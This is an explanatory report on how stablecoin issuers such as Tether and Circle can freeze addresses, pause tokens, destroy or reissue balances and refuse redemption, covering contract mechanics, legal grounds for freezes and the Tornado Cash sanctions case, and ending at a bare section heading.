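# Stablecoin issuer freezes as a way to stop on-chain payments

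## Stablecoins, their issuers and the points where a payment can be stopped

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to always be worth the same as a unit of ordinary currency, usually one US dollar. It exists on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Its issuer is the company that creates the token and buys it back. Texas A&M Bush School's *Understanding Stablecoins* (2025) describes the business as two promises, to create a new coin for $1 and to redeem an existing one for $1, backed by a large reserve of assets.

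The two largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Both companies can freeze an account, which stops it from sending their token. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) lists freezes of very different sizes. Tether froze $182 million in USDT linked to Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, while Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC at addresses connected with Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide their origin.

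Issuers have mostly used freezes against theft and sanctions evasion. A newer use could be to stop AI programs from making payments nobody wants. How well freezes can serve either purpose depends on how a stablecoin payment works and who can interrupt it.

### One $10 payment, from signature to final record

Suppose a customer pays a translator $10 in USDC on Ethereum, one of the blockchains where the token circulates. The customer and the translator each have an address, an account identifier that on Ethereum looks like a string of forty letters and digits. Any person or program can generate as many addresses as they like, in seconds, for free and without anyone's permission.

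The customer's address has a private key, a secret number too large to guess. Whoever has the key can spend from the address. Many people leave their keys with a company such as an exchange. If the customer instead keeps the key on a phone or a small hardware device, which is called self-custody, no bank or exchange has to approve a payment.

The customer's wallet app now writes an instruction to subtract 10 USDC from the customer's balance and add it to the translator's. The instruction goes to the USDC token contract rather than to the translator. This contract is the program on the blockchain that records how many USDC each address holds and applies the rules for transfers. The app uses the private key to compute a signature, which anyone can check and nobody can forge without the key. Because the signature covers the amount and the recipient, no one who passes the instruction along can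 change either.

The app sends the signed instruction to the network with a small fee in ether, Ethereum's native coin. Block producers (on Ethereum, "validators") take turns adding a batch of transactions to the ledger, about one batch every twelve seconds. Once a block producer includes the instruction, the contract's code checks that the customer has at least 10 USDC and that Circle has frozen neither address, then changes the two balances. If a check fails, the balances stay the same and the customer loses only the fee.

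Settlement is the point at which the money belongs to the translator and the customer can no longer take it back. The translator sees the $10 within seconds. After about 15 minutes, the record is final under Ethereum's rules, meaning validators could reverse it only by forfeiting at least a third of all the ether they have deposited. A card company can reverse a purchase weeks later, but this payment has no equivalent mechanism. A freeze after settlement holds the $10 where it is without returning it to the customer, so it is useful only if the money has not yet moved on.

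To turn the tokens into dollars, someone eventually has to redeem them with Circle, which pays out of its reserve and deletes the tokens. The translator will probably never deal with Circle, because holders usually sell their tokens on an exchange and withdraw the proceeds to a bank. The exchange or another large customer then returns tokens to the issuer in bulk. A few firms can account for most of these returns. According to figures from the data firm CryptoQuant in iProUP's *¿Señal de alerta en el mercado?* (2026), two exchanges, Bitfinex and Binance, accounted for about 89% of the USDT returned to Tether's treasury during a recent wave of redemptions. Tether then destroyed $8 billion of the returned USDT.

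### Tether, Circle and what a holder depends on

USDT is by far the larger token. iProUP's *Circle, Paxos y Ripple superaron a Tether en un ranking de emisores* (2026) put it at about $173 billion on 1 December 2026, or about 62% of the stablecoin market. Tether, a private company licensed by El Salvador, publishes quarterly reserve statements prepared by the accounting firm BDO.

Circle, which trades on the New York Stock Exchange, had $73.9 billion of USDC in circulation at the end of September 2026 (The Block, *Circle reports $865 million in Q3 revenue and reserve income*, 2026). By 12 November this had fallen to $69.89 billion (EconoTimes, *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days*, 2026). The total supply of dollar stablecoins also fell, from $303.0 billion at the end of 2025 to $282.2 billion on 26 November 2026 (CoinLab, *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026,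 first annual drop since 2023*, 2026). The two issuers still account for about 85% of dollar stablecoins by EconoTimes' count, so together they can freeze most of the supply.

USDC looks bigger, though, when measured by transaction volume rather than by the amount in circulation. Circle claims 79% of all stablecoin transaction volume for the third quarter of 2026, according to COINTURK's *Circle, USDC'nin stabilcoin işlem hacmindeki payının %79'a çıktığını açıkladı*. The Block puts USDC's volume at $13.9 trillion, or about $151 billion a day. Partz's *Stablecoin redemptions hit $12B in 30 days, echoing 2022 bear market* cites a count by the research firm Kaiko, which found an average of $157 billion a day for USDT and USDC together in the following quarter. The quarters differ, but the two counts seem unlikely to use the same method, and Circle's share is best treated as the company's own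 figure.

Someone who holds either token in self-custody still depends on the issuer. The private key lets its owner sign instructions to the USDC program, but Circle holds the administrative rights over that program, so a valid signature from a frozen address has no effect. The issuers also hold the reserves that back the tokens, and those reserves are not on the blockchain. Tether keeps over 80% of its reserves in US Treasury securities, according to the Bush School, and Circle holds US government securities behind USDC, according to Bloomberg's *Circle Surges the Most Since IPO After Results Top Estimates* (2026). The holder has a claim on a company, and the token is worth a dollar for as long as people expect the company to honour that claim.

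Unlike a USDC balance, an ether balance is part of the ledger itself. No company administers a contract over it, and nobody has promised to redeem it. Holding ether in self-custody therefore removes nearly every intermediary, while holding USDC that way removes the bank and the exchange but not the issuer.

### Payments that a program makes by itself

An agent payment is one that an AI program starts and authorises without a person approving it individually. A standing order at a bank also runs unattended, but a person sets the payee and amount in advance. An agent may choose the merchant, negotiate the price and send the money itself, according to the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026). Often the program only signs the payment, and a separate service called the facilitator checks it and submits it to the blockchain.

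Agent payments are small so far. The trading firm Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin, counted 176 million transactions worth just over $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 41 cents each. The median was between 1 and 10 cents, and 76% of the payments were below 30 cents, so the remaining quarter must have carried at least two thirds of the money. A mechanism for stopping agent payments would therefore have to handle both a modest number of payments large enough to matter individually and a very large number of tiny ones that matter only in aggregate.

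Keyrock also found that 98.6% of the transactions used USDC. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, puts the share at over 99% for x402, a protocol for paying over ordinary web requests, according to COINTURK. The two figures agree closely, though Allaire has an obvious interest in the number and OpenZeppelin sells security services to this market. If the figures are roughly right, almost any issuer freeze on agent payments would currently have to come from Circle, because few of these payments use Tether's larger token.

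### Who can stop the payment

Six parties could have stopped the $10 payment, some of them only if an AI program had sent it. They appear here roughly in the order the payment reaches them, except that the issuer can act at any stage.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Payer's software | Whether the payment gets a signature at all, including any spending limit the payer has set |
| Wallet provider | The app that prepares and sends the instruction, and also the private key if the customer has left it with the provider |
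| Facilitator | Whether it passes a signed agent payment on to the blockchain |
| Issuer | Whether an address can send the token, and whether the company will pay dollars for it |
| Block producers | Which transactions enter the ledger |
| Exchange at the cash-out | Whether its own customer can sell the tokens and withdraw money to a bank |

Stopping a payment costs least before it is signed, because nothing has happened yet and nobody has to be compensated. But the fault also tends to be at this stage. A thief with a stolen key does not use the victim's software, and a malfunctioning agent may itself be the payer's software. A wallet provider can stop payments more reliably if it holds the key. If the customer holds it, the provider can block a payment only in its own app, and the customer can load the key into another one. Sellers can similarly avoid a facilitator's block by switching to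 a competitor.

A single validator can delay a transaction by leaving it out of its block, but only until another validator includes it. To block the transaction permanently, validators have to coordinate or build a freezing function into the network's software. Most networks have no such function. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks that found an active one in 16 and another 19 networks that could add one with fairly minor changes. Sui, one of the networks with a freezing function, used it in 2025 to freeze $162 million stolen from Cetus, an exchange running on Sui. A vote with 90.9% of the stake then approved a recovery.

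Most stolen money must eventually pass through an exchange if the thief wants dollars, and the exchange can stop it there. Julio Moreno of CryptoQuant told Partz that exchanges also hold 51% of the USDT on Ethereum. However, an exchange cannot stop tokens that a thief keeps elsewhere or spends directly.

Among the parties in the table, only the issuer can freeze an address it has never dealt with and do so without cooperation from the payer, the payee or the network's operators. The freeze covers only the issuer's own token, so any ether at the same address can still be moved. Elem and Talmon's classification sorts emergency measures by how much they affect (a whole network, one asset, one application, one feature of an application, or particular accounts) and by who can trigger them (a small set of keyholders, an appointed body, or a vote). It lists issuer blacklists under both assets and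 accounts, which reflects that a freeze applies to one token at a particular address. In both categories, a small set of keyholders can trigger the measure.

### Five tests for a brake

A way to stop payments is useful if it passes the following tests. Passing one can make it harder to pass another, since the quickest way to decide is usually to look at less evidence.

1. It reaches the right payments. A freeze should catch the thief or the faulty program and leave everyone else alone. Elem and Talmon expect narrow measures to do less damage to bystanders and to need better evidence about who is behind an address. Across 705 thefts and other exploits they found that measures aimed at single accounts or features contained the loss no worse than measures that stopped a whole application or network, and were slightly faster at the median. That is encouraging for freezes, although the breadth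 of a measure is only their stand-in for the harm it could do, and a narrow freeze on the wrong address is still wrong.

2. Someone may use it. A company or official needs both the technical power and a legal or contractual ground for using it. The power has a price even when it lies idle, because an attacker could capture it, its holder could abuse it, and users who know it exists may trust the system less. Elem and Talmon treat this as a standing cost to set against whatever the power saves in an emergency.

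3. It acts in time. What counts is the freeze delay, the time between the first unwanted transfer and the moment the freeze takes effect on the blockchain. A few keyholders can move faster than a committee, and a committee faster than a general vote, at least in principle; in Elem and Talmon's data the time to containment does vary with who holds the trigger. They also find that a few catastrophic incidents account for a disproportionate share of all losses. A good average delay is therefore little comfort if the delay is long in the handful of cases where the most money is leaving.

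4. The activity does not simply move elsewhere. Addresses are free, and a payer who expects a freeze can exchange USDC for ether or for another stablecoin before it comes. A brake that catches only people who did not think of this may still be worth having, but its value will tend to fall as more of them learn.

5. It can be released. Some freezes will hit the wrong person, and others will outlast their reason. Elem and Talmon borrow a warning here from constitutional law, where temporary emergency powers have a habit of becoming permanent through repeated renewal; their example is Israel's state of emergency, in force since 1948. A stablecoin freeze does not even need renewing. The address stays on the list until the issuer takes it off.

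## Freezing one address, pausing a whole token, or refusing redemption

The contracts behind USDT and USDC are public, so anyone can see which commands an issuer can give and which transfers those commands block. Alchemy, a company that makes tools for blockchain developers, reproduces the full source code of USDT on Ethereum, and Circle publishes a design document for USDC. Both contracts have a command to freeze an address and one to pause the whole token. They differ in what a frozen address can still do, and only USDT's contract has a command to delete a frozen balance. Outside the contract, an issuer can refuse to redeem tokens for dollars.

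### Who can give the commands

USDT's contract has one privileged address, the owner. *Tether USDT smart contract* (rya-sge, 2025) lists the functions reserved for the owner, including pausing the token, editing the blacklist and destroying a blacklisted balance. In the source code, the owner can also issue new tokens and redirect the contract to a replacement. On Ethereum, the owner is a multisig, an account that acts only when several keyholders sign, according to *USDT Blacklist 2026* (BlockSec, 2026), a guide by a company that sells blockchain monitoring.

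Circle divides these powers among separate roles. The pauser stops and restarts the token, the blacklister freezes addresses, and the master minter decides who may create USDC and how much. An admin can replace the contract's code. Circle controls every role, so no outsider has a veto. Separating the roles limits the damage from a stolen key, because someone who took the blacklister's key could freeze and unfreeze addresses but could not create USDC. Someone who took over Tether's owner account would have all of its powers at once, but would first have to steal several keys because the account is a multisig.

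### What a freeze changes

To freeze an address on Ethereum, Tether calls `addBlackList` with the address, which the code labels `_evilUser`. The contract flags the address and writes a public log entry, but leaves the balance unchanged. When the address tries to send USDT, the contract checks that the token is not paused and that the sender is not flagged. The transfer fails because the sender is flagged. Tether can lift the freeze with `removeBlackList`, which removes the flag.

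A freeze applies to an entire address. If an address holds 1,000 USDT and 50 of them came from a thief, Tether can freeze all 1,000 or none. USDC works the same way, since Circle's blacklister can only block whole accounts.

The holder of a frozen USDT address can still move ether and other tokens, and can also collect USDT from unfrozen addresses that have granted it an allowance. An allowance lets one address take up to a set amount of tokens from another, and many blockchain services use allowances to collect tokens from customers instead of waiting for customers to send them. When an address collects USDT this way, the contract checks whether the address the tokens come from is frozen, but does not check the address collecting them.

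A scammer who has tricked people into approving an allowance can keep taking their USDT after Tether freezes his address, as long as he sends the tokens to an address that is not frozen. The victims would have to cancel their allowances to stop him. USDC's contract prevents this because a frozen address cannot take tokens from anyone. Since version 2.2, a frozen USDC address has been able to approve allowances, but no tokens can move under them, and Circle's document calls such approvals meaningless.

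### Freezing the payer and freezing the payee

The biggest difference between the two tokens is whether a frozen address can receive them. USDC's contract blocks transfers both from and to a frozen address, while USDT's contract on Ethereum checks only the sender. If the issuer freezes the translator before the customer pays the $10 owed, the payment fails in USDC but goes through in USDT, whereas freezing the customer blocks it in both.

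| Frozen address | $10 payment in USDC | $10 payment in USDT on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Fails; the customer still has the $10 but cannot spend it | Fails; the customer still has the $10 but cannot spend it |
| Translator | Fails; the customer still has the $10 and can spend it elsewhere | Succeeds; the customer has paid and the translator cannot spend the $10 |

Suppose the "translator" is a fraudulent shop. If Circle freezes its address, later USDC payments to it fail, so customers keep their money. If Tether freezes it, later USDT payments still go through and get stuck at the frozen address, and customers need Tether's help to get their money back. A wallet app could prevent this by checking whether the recipient's address is frozen before sending, since the USDT contract lets anyone look this up.

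USDT's rule works better when a thief moves tokens from one of his addresses to another that the issuer has just frozen. With USDT the tokens arrive and he can no longer move them, whereas with USDC the transfer fails, the tokens stay at the unfrozen address, and he can try another destination. USDT's rule catches only a thief who does not check the list of frozen addresses, but a script that moves money through a fixed series of addresses may not check it.

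Freezing the payer has the same effect in both tokens, and it also stops payments signed in advance. If Circle freezes a USDC holder after they sign a payment but before another party submits it, the transfer fails.

### Pausing the whole token

Tether can pause the whole token on a blockchain by calling `pause`, which stops USDT transfers from every address, including transfers made under an allowance. During a pause, holders can still approve allowances, and Tether can still issue tokens, freeze addresses and destroy frozen balances.

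Circle's broader pause stops transfers, approvals, and the creation and deletion of USDC, so ordinary redemption on that blockchain stops as well. Circle can still freeze addresses, remove minters, reassign roles and replace the code, which it may need to do to fix the problem. The design document gives two reasons for a pause, a serious bug and a serious key compromise, so Circle designed it for a fault in the token itself rather than for one bad holder.

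A pause would also hurt people who were not trying to pay anyone. On a blockchain lending service, a borrower might deposit ether as collateral and borrow USDC. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the price of ether falls too far, anyone may repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount. This protects the lenders. While USDC was paused, however, nobody could repay the loan in it. If ether kept falling, the collateral could become worth less than the debt, and the lenders would lose money.

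Circle has used token-wide stops to shut down USDC on particular blockchains. It announced that it would freeze all USDC remaining on the Flow blockchain on 3 September 2024, before a network upgrade, then record every balance and redeem the tokens manually. It has planned the same for Noble, another blockchain, with 13 October 2026 as the last day for creating USDC and a full pause on 12 January 2027, followed by manual redemption from the next day. CoinGape's *Circle Moves to Shut Down Legacy USDC Transfer Protocol* still gave the January date on 1 December 2026.

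Circle announced both shutdowns in advance so that holders could leave, whereas a pause against a thief would need to come without warning. Neither shutdown tested a sudden stop on a busy network. It is less clear whether Tether has ever paused USDT. Checking the contract's public log would settle this, because the contract records every pause there. BlockSec's history of the USDT blacklist from 2017 to July 2026 mentions no pause, but that is weak evidence because the history is about freezes of individual addresses.

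### Destroying frozen tokens and issuing new ones

To return frozen money to a victim, Tether cannot simply transfer it, because USDT's contract has no function that moves tokens out of someone's address without that person's key or permission. Tether instead deletes the tokens and creates new ones elsewhere, in three steps:

1. Tether freezes the address. The function that destroys a balance, `destroyBlackFunds`, works only on a frozen address.
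2. Tether calls that function, which sets the balance to zero and subtracts the same amount from the total supply.
3. Tether issues the same number of new tokens. They first go to its own owner address, and Tether then sends them to the victim or an authority in an ordinary transfer.

For example, suppose the total supply is 1,000,000 USDT and a thief's address holds 1,000. After the second step, the supply is 999,000. After the third step, it is 1,000,000 again, and the victim has the 1,000. Tether needs no extra dollars in reserve, because the number of tokens it has promised to redeem has not changed.

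Tether cannot undo the second step, destroying the frozen balance. BlockSec points out that the contract has no function for restoring a destroyed balance, so Tether could correct a mistake only by issuing new tokens. The destroy function takes an address but no amount, so it deletes everything there. If an innocent person's payment arrived after the freeze, Tether would destroy that too and would have to compensate the sender. The address stays on the blacklist afterwards, so any USDT that arrives later is also stuck.

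Nothing in the contract makes Tether replace the USDT it destroys. If it destroyed 1,000 USDT and never issued replacements, it would owe holders $1,000 less while its reserves stayed the same. Tether would gain that amount unless it paid someone in another way. Outsiders can see each destruction and each new issue on the blockchain, but BlockSec warns that linking the two requires evidence from the particular case. BlockSec says that in civil forfeiture cases, reissue usually comes six to eighteen months after the freeze. Qin and colleagues had already counted almost 44 million destroyed USDT by 2021.

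By contrast, Circle cannot take or burn (delete) USDC held at a frozen address. According to Circle's design document, only an approved minter can burn USDC, and only from its own balance, and a frozen holder cannot send tokens to a minter. Another role, the rescuer, can recover tokens stuck in the USDC contract itself but not tokens at a holder's address. BlockSec's guide claims that Circle can burn frozen tokens, but the design document is the better source on this point because it describes each function and who may call it.

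Circle could still compensate a victim by creating new USDC. But the frozen tokens would remain part of the supply, so Circle would need another dollar in reserve for each new token unless it no longer owed anything on the frozen ones. It could also lift the freeze for someone who has the private key and has agreed, or been ordered, to return the money. Or it could add a function to destroy frozen tokens, because USDC's permanent address passes users' instructions to a separate program that Circle can replace.

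USDC's published design has no function for burning someone else's balance, which may matter legally. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, covers orders to "seize, freeze, burn, or prevent the transfer" of an issuer's tokens, according to the definition quoted in *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a law firm's guide. Circle can carry out an order to freeze with the published design, but an order to burn someone else's balance would seem to require new code or the holder's cooperation.

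### Refusing to redeem

An issuer can also let a token move freely but refuse to redeem it for dollars. This alone does little to stop a thief, who would normally sell the tokens on an exchange. Circle creates and redeems USDC only for businesses and institutions, according to Forkast's *Circle to cease USDC minting for retail customers*.

If stolen USDC reaches an exchange that redeems tokens in bulk, Circle cannot pick out the stolen tokens, because USDC tokens have no serial numbers. To block them, Circle would have to refuse all or part of the exchange's redemption, and the exchange would bear the loss rather than the thief. Refusing redemption is more useful against a direct customer of Circle.

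An issuer can also withdraw from a whole blockchain. Tether no longer issues or redeems USDT on some blockchains, according to BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper*. Without redemption, a token is worth only what a buyer will pay for it. When Circle left the Tron blockchain, however, its customers could move their USDC to another network or redeem it, as Blockworks' *Circle cites compliance as it discontinues USDC on Tron* reported.

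Refusing redemption is much more effective when the token is also paused. On Noble, anyone who still holds USDC after 12 January 2027 will have to apply to Circle, meet its compliance requirements and show control of the wallet. Thieves would have to identify themselves to be paid, but so would all other holders, including people who have never dealt with Circle.

### Separate blockchains and bridged copies

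Each blockchain where an issuer operates has its own token contract and its own list of frozen addresses. Circle's *Release notes* (2026) record new contracts on Pharos in April and on Cronos in June. According to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny*, Circle's policy on blocking addresses applies on every blockchain where it issues its stablecoins. But adding an address to one list does not change the others, so if a thief holds tokens on two blockchains, the issuer has to freeze the thief's address on both.

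USDT's two main freeze lists, on Ethereum and Tron, are separate. On 26 July 2026, BlockSec counted 2,696 frozen addresses with $1.98 billion on Ethereum and 6,901 with $3.71 billion on Tron. The code can also differ between networks. A frozen address can still receive USDT on Ethereum, but BlockSec says that USDT behaves differently on networks such as Solana and Avalanche, so a frozen address may not be able to receive it there.

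Some tokens called USDT or USDC are copies issued by a bridge, a service that connects two blockchains. The bridge usually keeps the original tokens on one blockchain and issues the same number of copies on the other. Whoever runs the copies' contract decides whether anyone can freeze them. BaseScan, a site for looking up Base blockchain records, lists one bridged version of USDT with about 24.6 million tokens and 447,872 holders. Adding one of those holders to Tether's Ethereum blacklist would not stop that holder's copies from moving on Base. Tether could instead freeze the originals that the bridge holds on Ethereum, but then none of the holders could exchange their copies for real USDT.

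Under Circle's *USDC-backed stablecoin specification*, a blockchain partner deploys its own token backed by USDC, and the owner of that contract, rather than Circle, typically has the administrative functions. Newer contracts for some bridged tokens include a blacklist. OpenZeppelin (2025) audited code for upgrading USDT on Arbitrum to USDT0, a version built to move between blockchains. The USDT0 contract meant to replace bridged USDT on Polygon, reviewed in a second audit (OpenZeppelin, 2025), has its own list of blocked addresses.

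Pausing a token on one blockchain can also affect holders on others. Osmosis, dYdX and dozens of other networks obtained their USDC through the Noble blockchain, according to Forkast. If Circle pauses the Noble contract, holders on those networks lose their normal route back to redeemable USDC.

Circle can also limit how much USDC moves between blockchains in one transaction. Its Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol deletes USDC on one blockchain and creates the same amount on another, so no bridge has to hold the originals. CoinGape reports that Circle began lowering the limit on the protocol's first version on 31 October 2026 and scheduled a complete stop for 1 December. The second version raised the maximum from $1 million to $10 million per transaction. Circle lowered the older limit only to retire old software, but a lower limit could also slow a large theft without freezing anyone. A thief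 could get around it by splitting the money into more transactions or using someone else's bridge.

### Money in a shared pool

A freeze is least precise when many people keep their tokens at one address. In lending and exchange services, depositors often send tokens to a contract that keeps its own record of what each of them is owed. The USDT or USDC contract records the whole pool as a single balance at one address, so the issuer cannot freeze one depositor's share without freezing everyone's.

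Qin and colleagues noted in 2021 that a thief has a reason to put stolen USDT into a pool, because the deposited tokens are unaffected if Tether later freezes his address. In return he receives a claim on the pool, usually another token that Tether does not control. To stop him from withdrawing USDT with that claim, Tether would have to freeze the pool, which would also trap the other depositors' USDT.

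They also described how such a freeze could start a bank run. Suppose ten people have equal shares in a pool with 50 million USDT and 50 million USDC, so each share is worth $10 million. If Tether freezes the pool, only the 50 million USDC can leave. Paying each person the full $10 million in USDC would use up the USDC after five withdrawals. In practice, the pool's pricing formula gives people less USDC per share as USDC becomes scarce, which makes it last longer. But the last to leave still lose the most, so everyone has a reason to leave first.

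When Qin and colleagues wrote, the USDC blacklist had eight addresses and this warning was mainly theoretical. In May 2026 Circle froze a pool belonging to Zama, a service that hides how much USDC each of its users holds. Bitcoinist's *Circle Blacklists Zama Protocol Address, Freezing $12.6M In User Funds* reports that about $12.4 million of the frozen money came from one wallet, which appeared to belong to an asset manager involved in a court case. That would leave about $200,000 belonging to other users. Circle had not explained the freeze when the article appeared, so the court case is only a possible reason.

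The Zama freeze was fairly precise by value, since more than 98% of the money came from the likely target, but the other users lost access to everything they had in the pool. Deciding whether to freeze would be much harder with a larger pool and a smaller share of suspect money, as with Aave, a large lending service that received funds in the Binance theft of October 2026.

Bridges have the same weakness. According to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*, in March 2026 Circle froze an Ethereum address that handled USDC transfers for a bridge to the Internet Computer, a blockchain developed by DFINITY. Everyone who moved USDC through that bridge depended on the address, whether or not they had anything to do with the reason for the freeze.

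| Control | Scope | Reversible? | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a USDC address | All USDC at one address on one blockchain, both sending and receiving | Yes | Refunds to the address fail; legitimate money there is stuck too |
| Freeze a USDT address on Ethereum | Sending from one address; receiving still works | Yes | New payments get stuck; the holder can still use allowances from other addresses |
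| Freeze a shared pool | All of that token in the pool | Yes, but losses from a run may remain | Innocent depositors lose access and may rush to withdraw other assets |
| Pause a token | Every holder on one blockchain | Yes | Payments stop, and borrowers cannot repay loans in the token |
| Destroy and reissue USDT | The whole balance of one frozen address | No; Tether can only issue replacements | Legitimate money at the address disappears until Tether replaces it |
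| Refuse redemption | A direct customer, or everyone on an abandoned blockchain | Yes | Tokens still move; an exchange may bear a loss meant for its customer |

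## The legal grounds for a freeze, and the Tornado Cash case

Tether and Circle can freeze any address at any time, because neither token contract checks whether the company has a legal reason. An issuer may freeze an address because the US Treasury has sanctioned the holder, a judge has issued a criminal seizure warrant, a civil court has ordered the freeze, or the issuer's own terms of service allow it. These grounds differ in who decides, how long the decision takes, and whether the issuer has any choice.

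### Who decides, and how fast

A designation is the Treasury's act of placing a person, company or address on its sanctions list. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) makes the decision without going to a court first. Its main power comes from a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from OFAC and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, explains how this works. The President declares an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and may then block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The President usually delegates this power to the Treasury Secretary, who passes it on to OFAC.

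Greenberg Traurig's *OFAC Sanctions Cryptocurrency Mixing Service for Allegedly Facilitating Money Laundering* notes that liability for violating these sanctions is strict. OFAC can therefore penalise a US company that lets a sanctioned party's money through, even if the company did not know whose money it was. This gives a US issuer a strong reason to freeze addresses as soon as OFAC lists them. Tether, which is not a US company, now acts about as quickly. On 14 July 2026 OFAC designated four addresses on the Tron blockchain that it tied to Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guard Corps, and BlockSec reports that Tether froze all four, which held $131 million, within hours. Officials take longer to build the case before a designation is published.

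A judge can issue a criminal seizure warrant if an investigator swears to facts showing that the tokens are probably connected with a crime. The judge usually decides without hearing from the holder. This can take only hours in an urgent case, but someone must first trace the money and write the application, so police may ask for a freeze before they have a warrant. Tether accepts such requests without a court order, according to BlockSec, whereas Circle has refused to act without one.

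A victim can also ask a civil court, without involving the police, for a temporary order that bars the holder from moving the tokens or requires the issuer to freeze them. Judges can grant such orders without warning the holder, sometimes within a day or two. However, the victim needs a lawyer, evidence of where the tokens went and a court with authority over the issuer, and often has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

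An issuer can act fastest under its own terms of service, in which it reserves the right to block addresses, because nobody outside the company has to approve the freeze. But most holders bought their tokens on an exchange and have never had an account with the issuer, so it is debatable whether they agreed to those terms.

Tether's own judgement may account for most frozen USDT addresses. BlockSec attributes the largest group to Tether's monitoring for scams, phishing and theft. This is an inference from the number and size of the freezes. Tether froze 4,163 addresses in 2025, far more than any published count of official requests, and most of the freezes were small. Tether does not publish its reasons for individual freezes, so unpublished police requests could explain some of them.

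| Ground | Who decides | Speed | Can the issuer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | OFAC | Immediate on publication, after preparation that may take weeks or longer | No, if it is a US company |
| Criminal seizure warrant | A judge, at an investigator's request | Hours to days after investigators trace the money | No, if the court has authority over it |
| Civil court order | A judge, at a claimant's request | Usually days | No, if the court has authority over it |
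| Terms of service | The issuer | Potentially minutes | Yes |

### The Treasury sanctions a program

The best-known test of a designation on a blockchain is the case of Tornado Cash, a mixing service on Ethereum. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether, into a pool and keeps a secret number. To withdraw later, the user proves mathematically that they know the secret number for one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the pool pays 1 ether to a new address. Every deposit in a pool is the same size, so an observer cannot match withdrawals to deposits by amount. The more people use a pool, the harder it is to guess which deposit a withdrawal came from. Most of the money was in ether, but there were also pools for USDC, USDT and a few other tokens.

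On 8 August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash and a set of its addresses to the sanctions list. It had sanctioned another mixing service, Blender.io, three months earlier. But according to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), the Tornado Cash action was the first time OFAC had designated a software protocol rather than an entity.

The announcement, U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), puts the money laundered through the service since 2019 at more than $7 billion. It names three sources:

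- more than $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group run by the North Korean state
- more than $96 million from the theft at the Harmony bridge on 24 June 2022
- at least $7.8 million from the theft at the Nomad bridge on 2 August 2022

These amounts add up to about $559 million, or 8% of the total. The announcement does not break down the other 92%, so it is hard to tell how much of the $7 billion was criminal money and how much came from people who wanted privacy for lawful reasons.

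OFAC designated Tornado Cash 45 days after the Harmony theft and six days after the Nomad theft. These intervals don't show how fast OFAC could have acted, because it was building a case against the service rather than pursuing the money from either theft. Still, a thief can empty an address in much less than six days.

From that day, US persons had to block any property of Tornado Cash that they held or controlled and report it to OFAC. They could not send anything to Tornado Cash or receive anything from it. But nobody can refuse an incoming payment on Ethereum. A commentator in Fortune's *US Treasury sanctions crypto mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) noted that someone who received a few dollars from the mixer without asking would presumably be technically violating the sanctions.

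### Circle freezes, Tether waits

Circle, a US company facing strict liability, froze the listed addresses the same day. They held only about $75,000 in USDC, but the freeze locked it for every depositor in the pools, whether or not they were innocent.

Tether did not freeze the addresses. According to BlockSec, it said on 24 August, sixteen days after the designation, that no law enforcement agency had specifically asked it to do so and that it was waiting for instructions. As a result, depositors' USDC was stuck in the mixer while USDT could still move.

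On 9 December 2023, sixteen months after the Tornado Cash designation, Tether announced that it would voluntarily freeze wallets on OFAC's list. It had adopted the policy on 1 December. According to BlockSec, Tether and OFAC were coordinating so closely by 2026 that some freezes came before the public announcement of sanctions. Tether has to base those early freezes on a request from the authorities and on its own terms, because the designation does not exist yet.

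Circle's freeze is good evidence that a government can make an issuer enforce sanctions on a public blockchain. Tether's delay suggests that this works best when the company is within the government's jurisdiction. Tether's later change of policy is weaker evidence of compulsion, since Tether calls it voluntary and a company of its size has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the US authorities.

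### The contracts kept running

Tornado Cash itself had no issuer or administrator who could turn it off. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) explains that the code could run without maintenance from its developers, one of whom had said in an interview that they designed it to be "unstoppable". After the designation, anyone willing to break US law, or not subject to it, could still send ether to the pools and withdraw it.

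The designation made the service less useful. US companies that had provided easy access to it stopped doing so, and many lawful users left. Thieves who stayed had fewer users to hide among. But deposits and withdrawals of ether never stopped.

Copying the service was another way around the sanctions. The code was open source, and Jerry Brito, who then ran the policy group Coin Center, told Fortune that someone would "no doubt" release it under a new name. He expected the copy to take some time to attract enough money, and a mixer pool with few deposits offers little privacy.

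Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze funds, so a study of it gives a better idea of what a designation achieves without a freeze. In *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024) examined 43 people and companies on OFAC's list whose entries included Bitcoin addresses. They compared the money moving through those addresses before the sanctions with the amounts in the following week, in the following month, and up to 11 February 2024. The sanctions appeared to work for about half of them, while the others kept moving funds through the addresses OFAC had published.

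The share of sanctioned groups that actually stopped could be well below half. The comparison starts from the listed addresses, and a group can switch to a new address for free, which would look like compliance in the data.

Zola and colleagues also found that the groups that continued tended to convert their money directly through exchanges rather than pass it through mixers or gambling sites. If this holds for other coins, a sanctioned mixer that keeps running may matter less than an exchange that accepts the money. But the sample is small, and many of the groups were not moving recently stolen money, which they would have the most need to hide.

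### Van Loon and the limits of a designation

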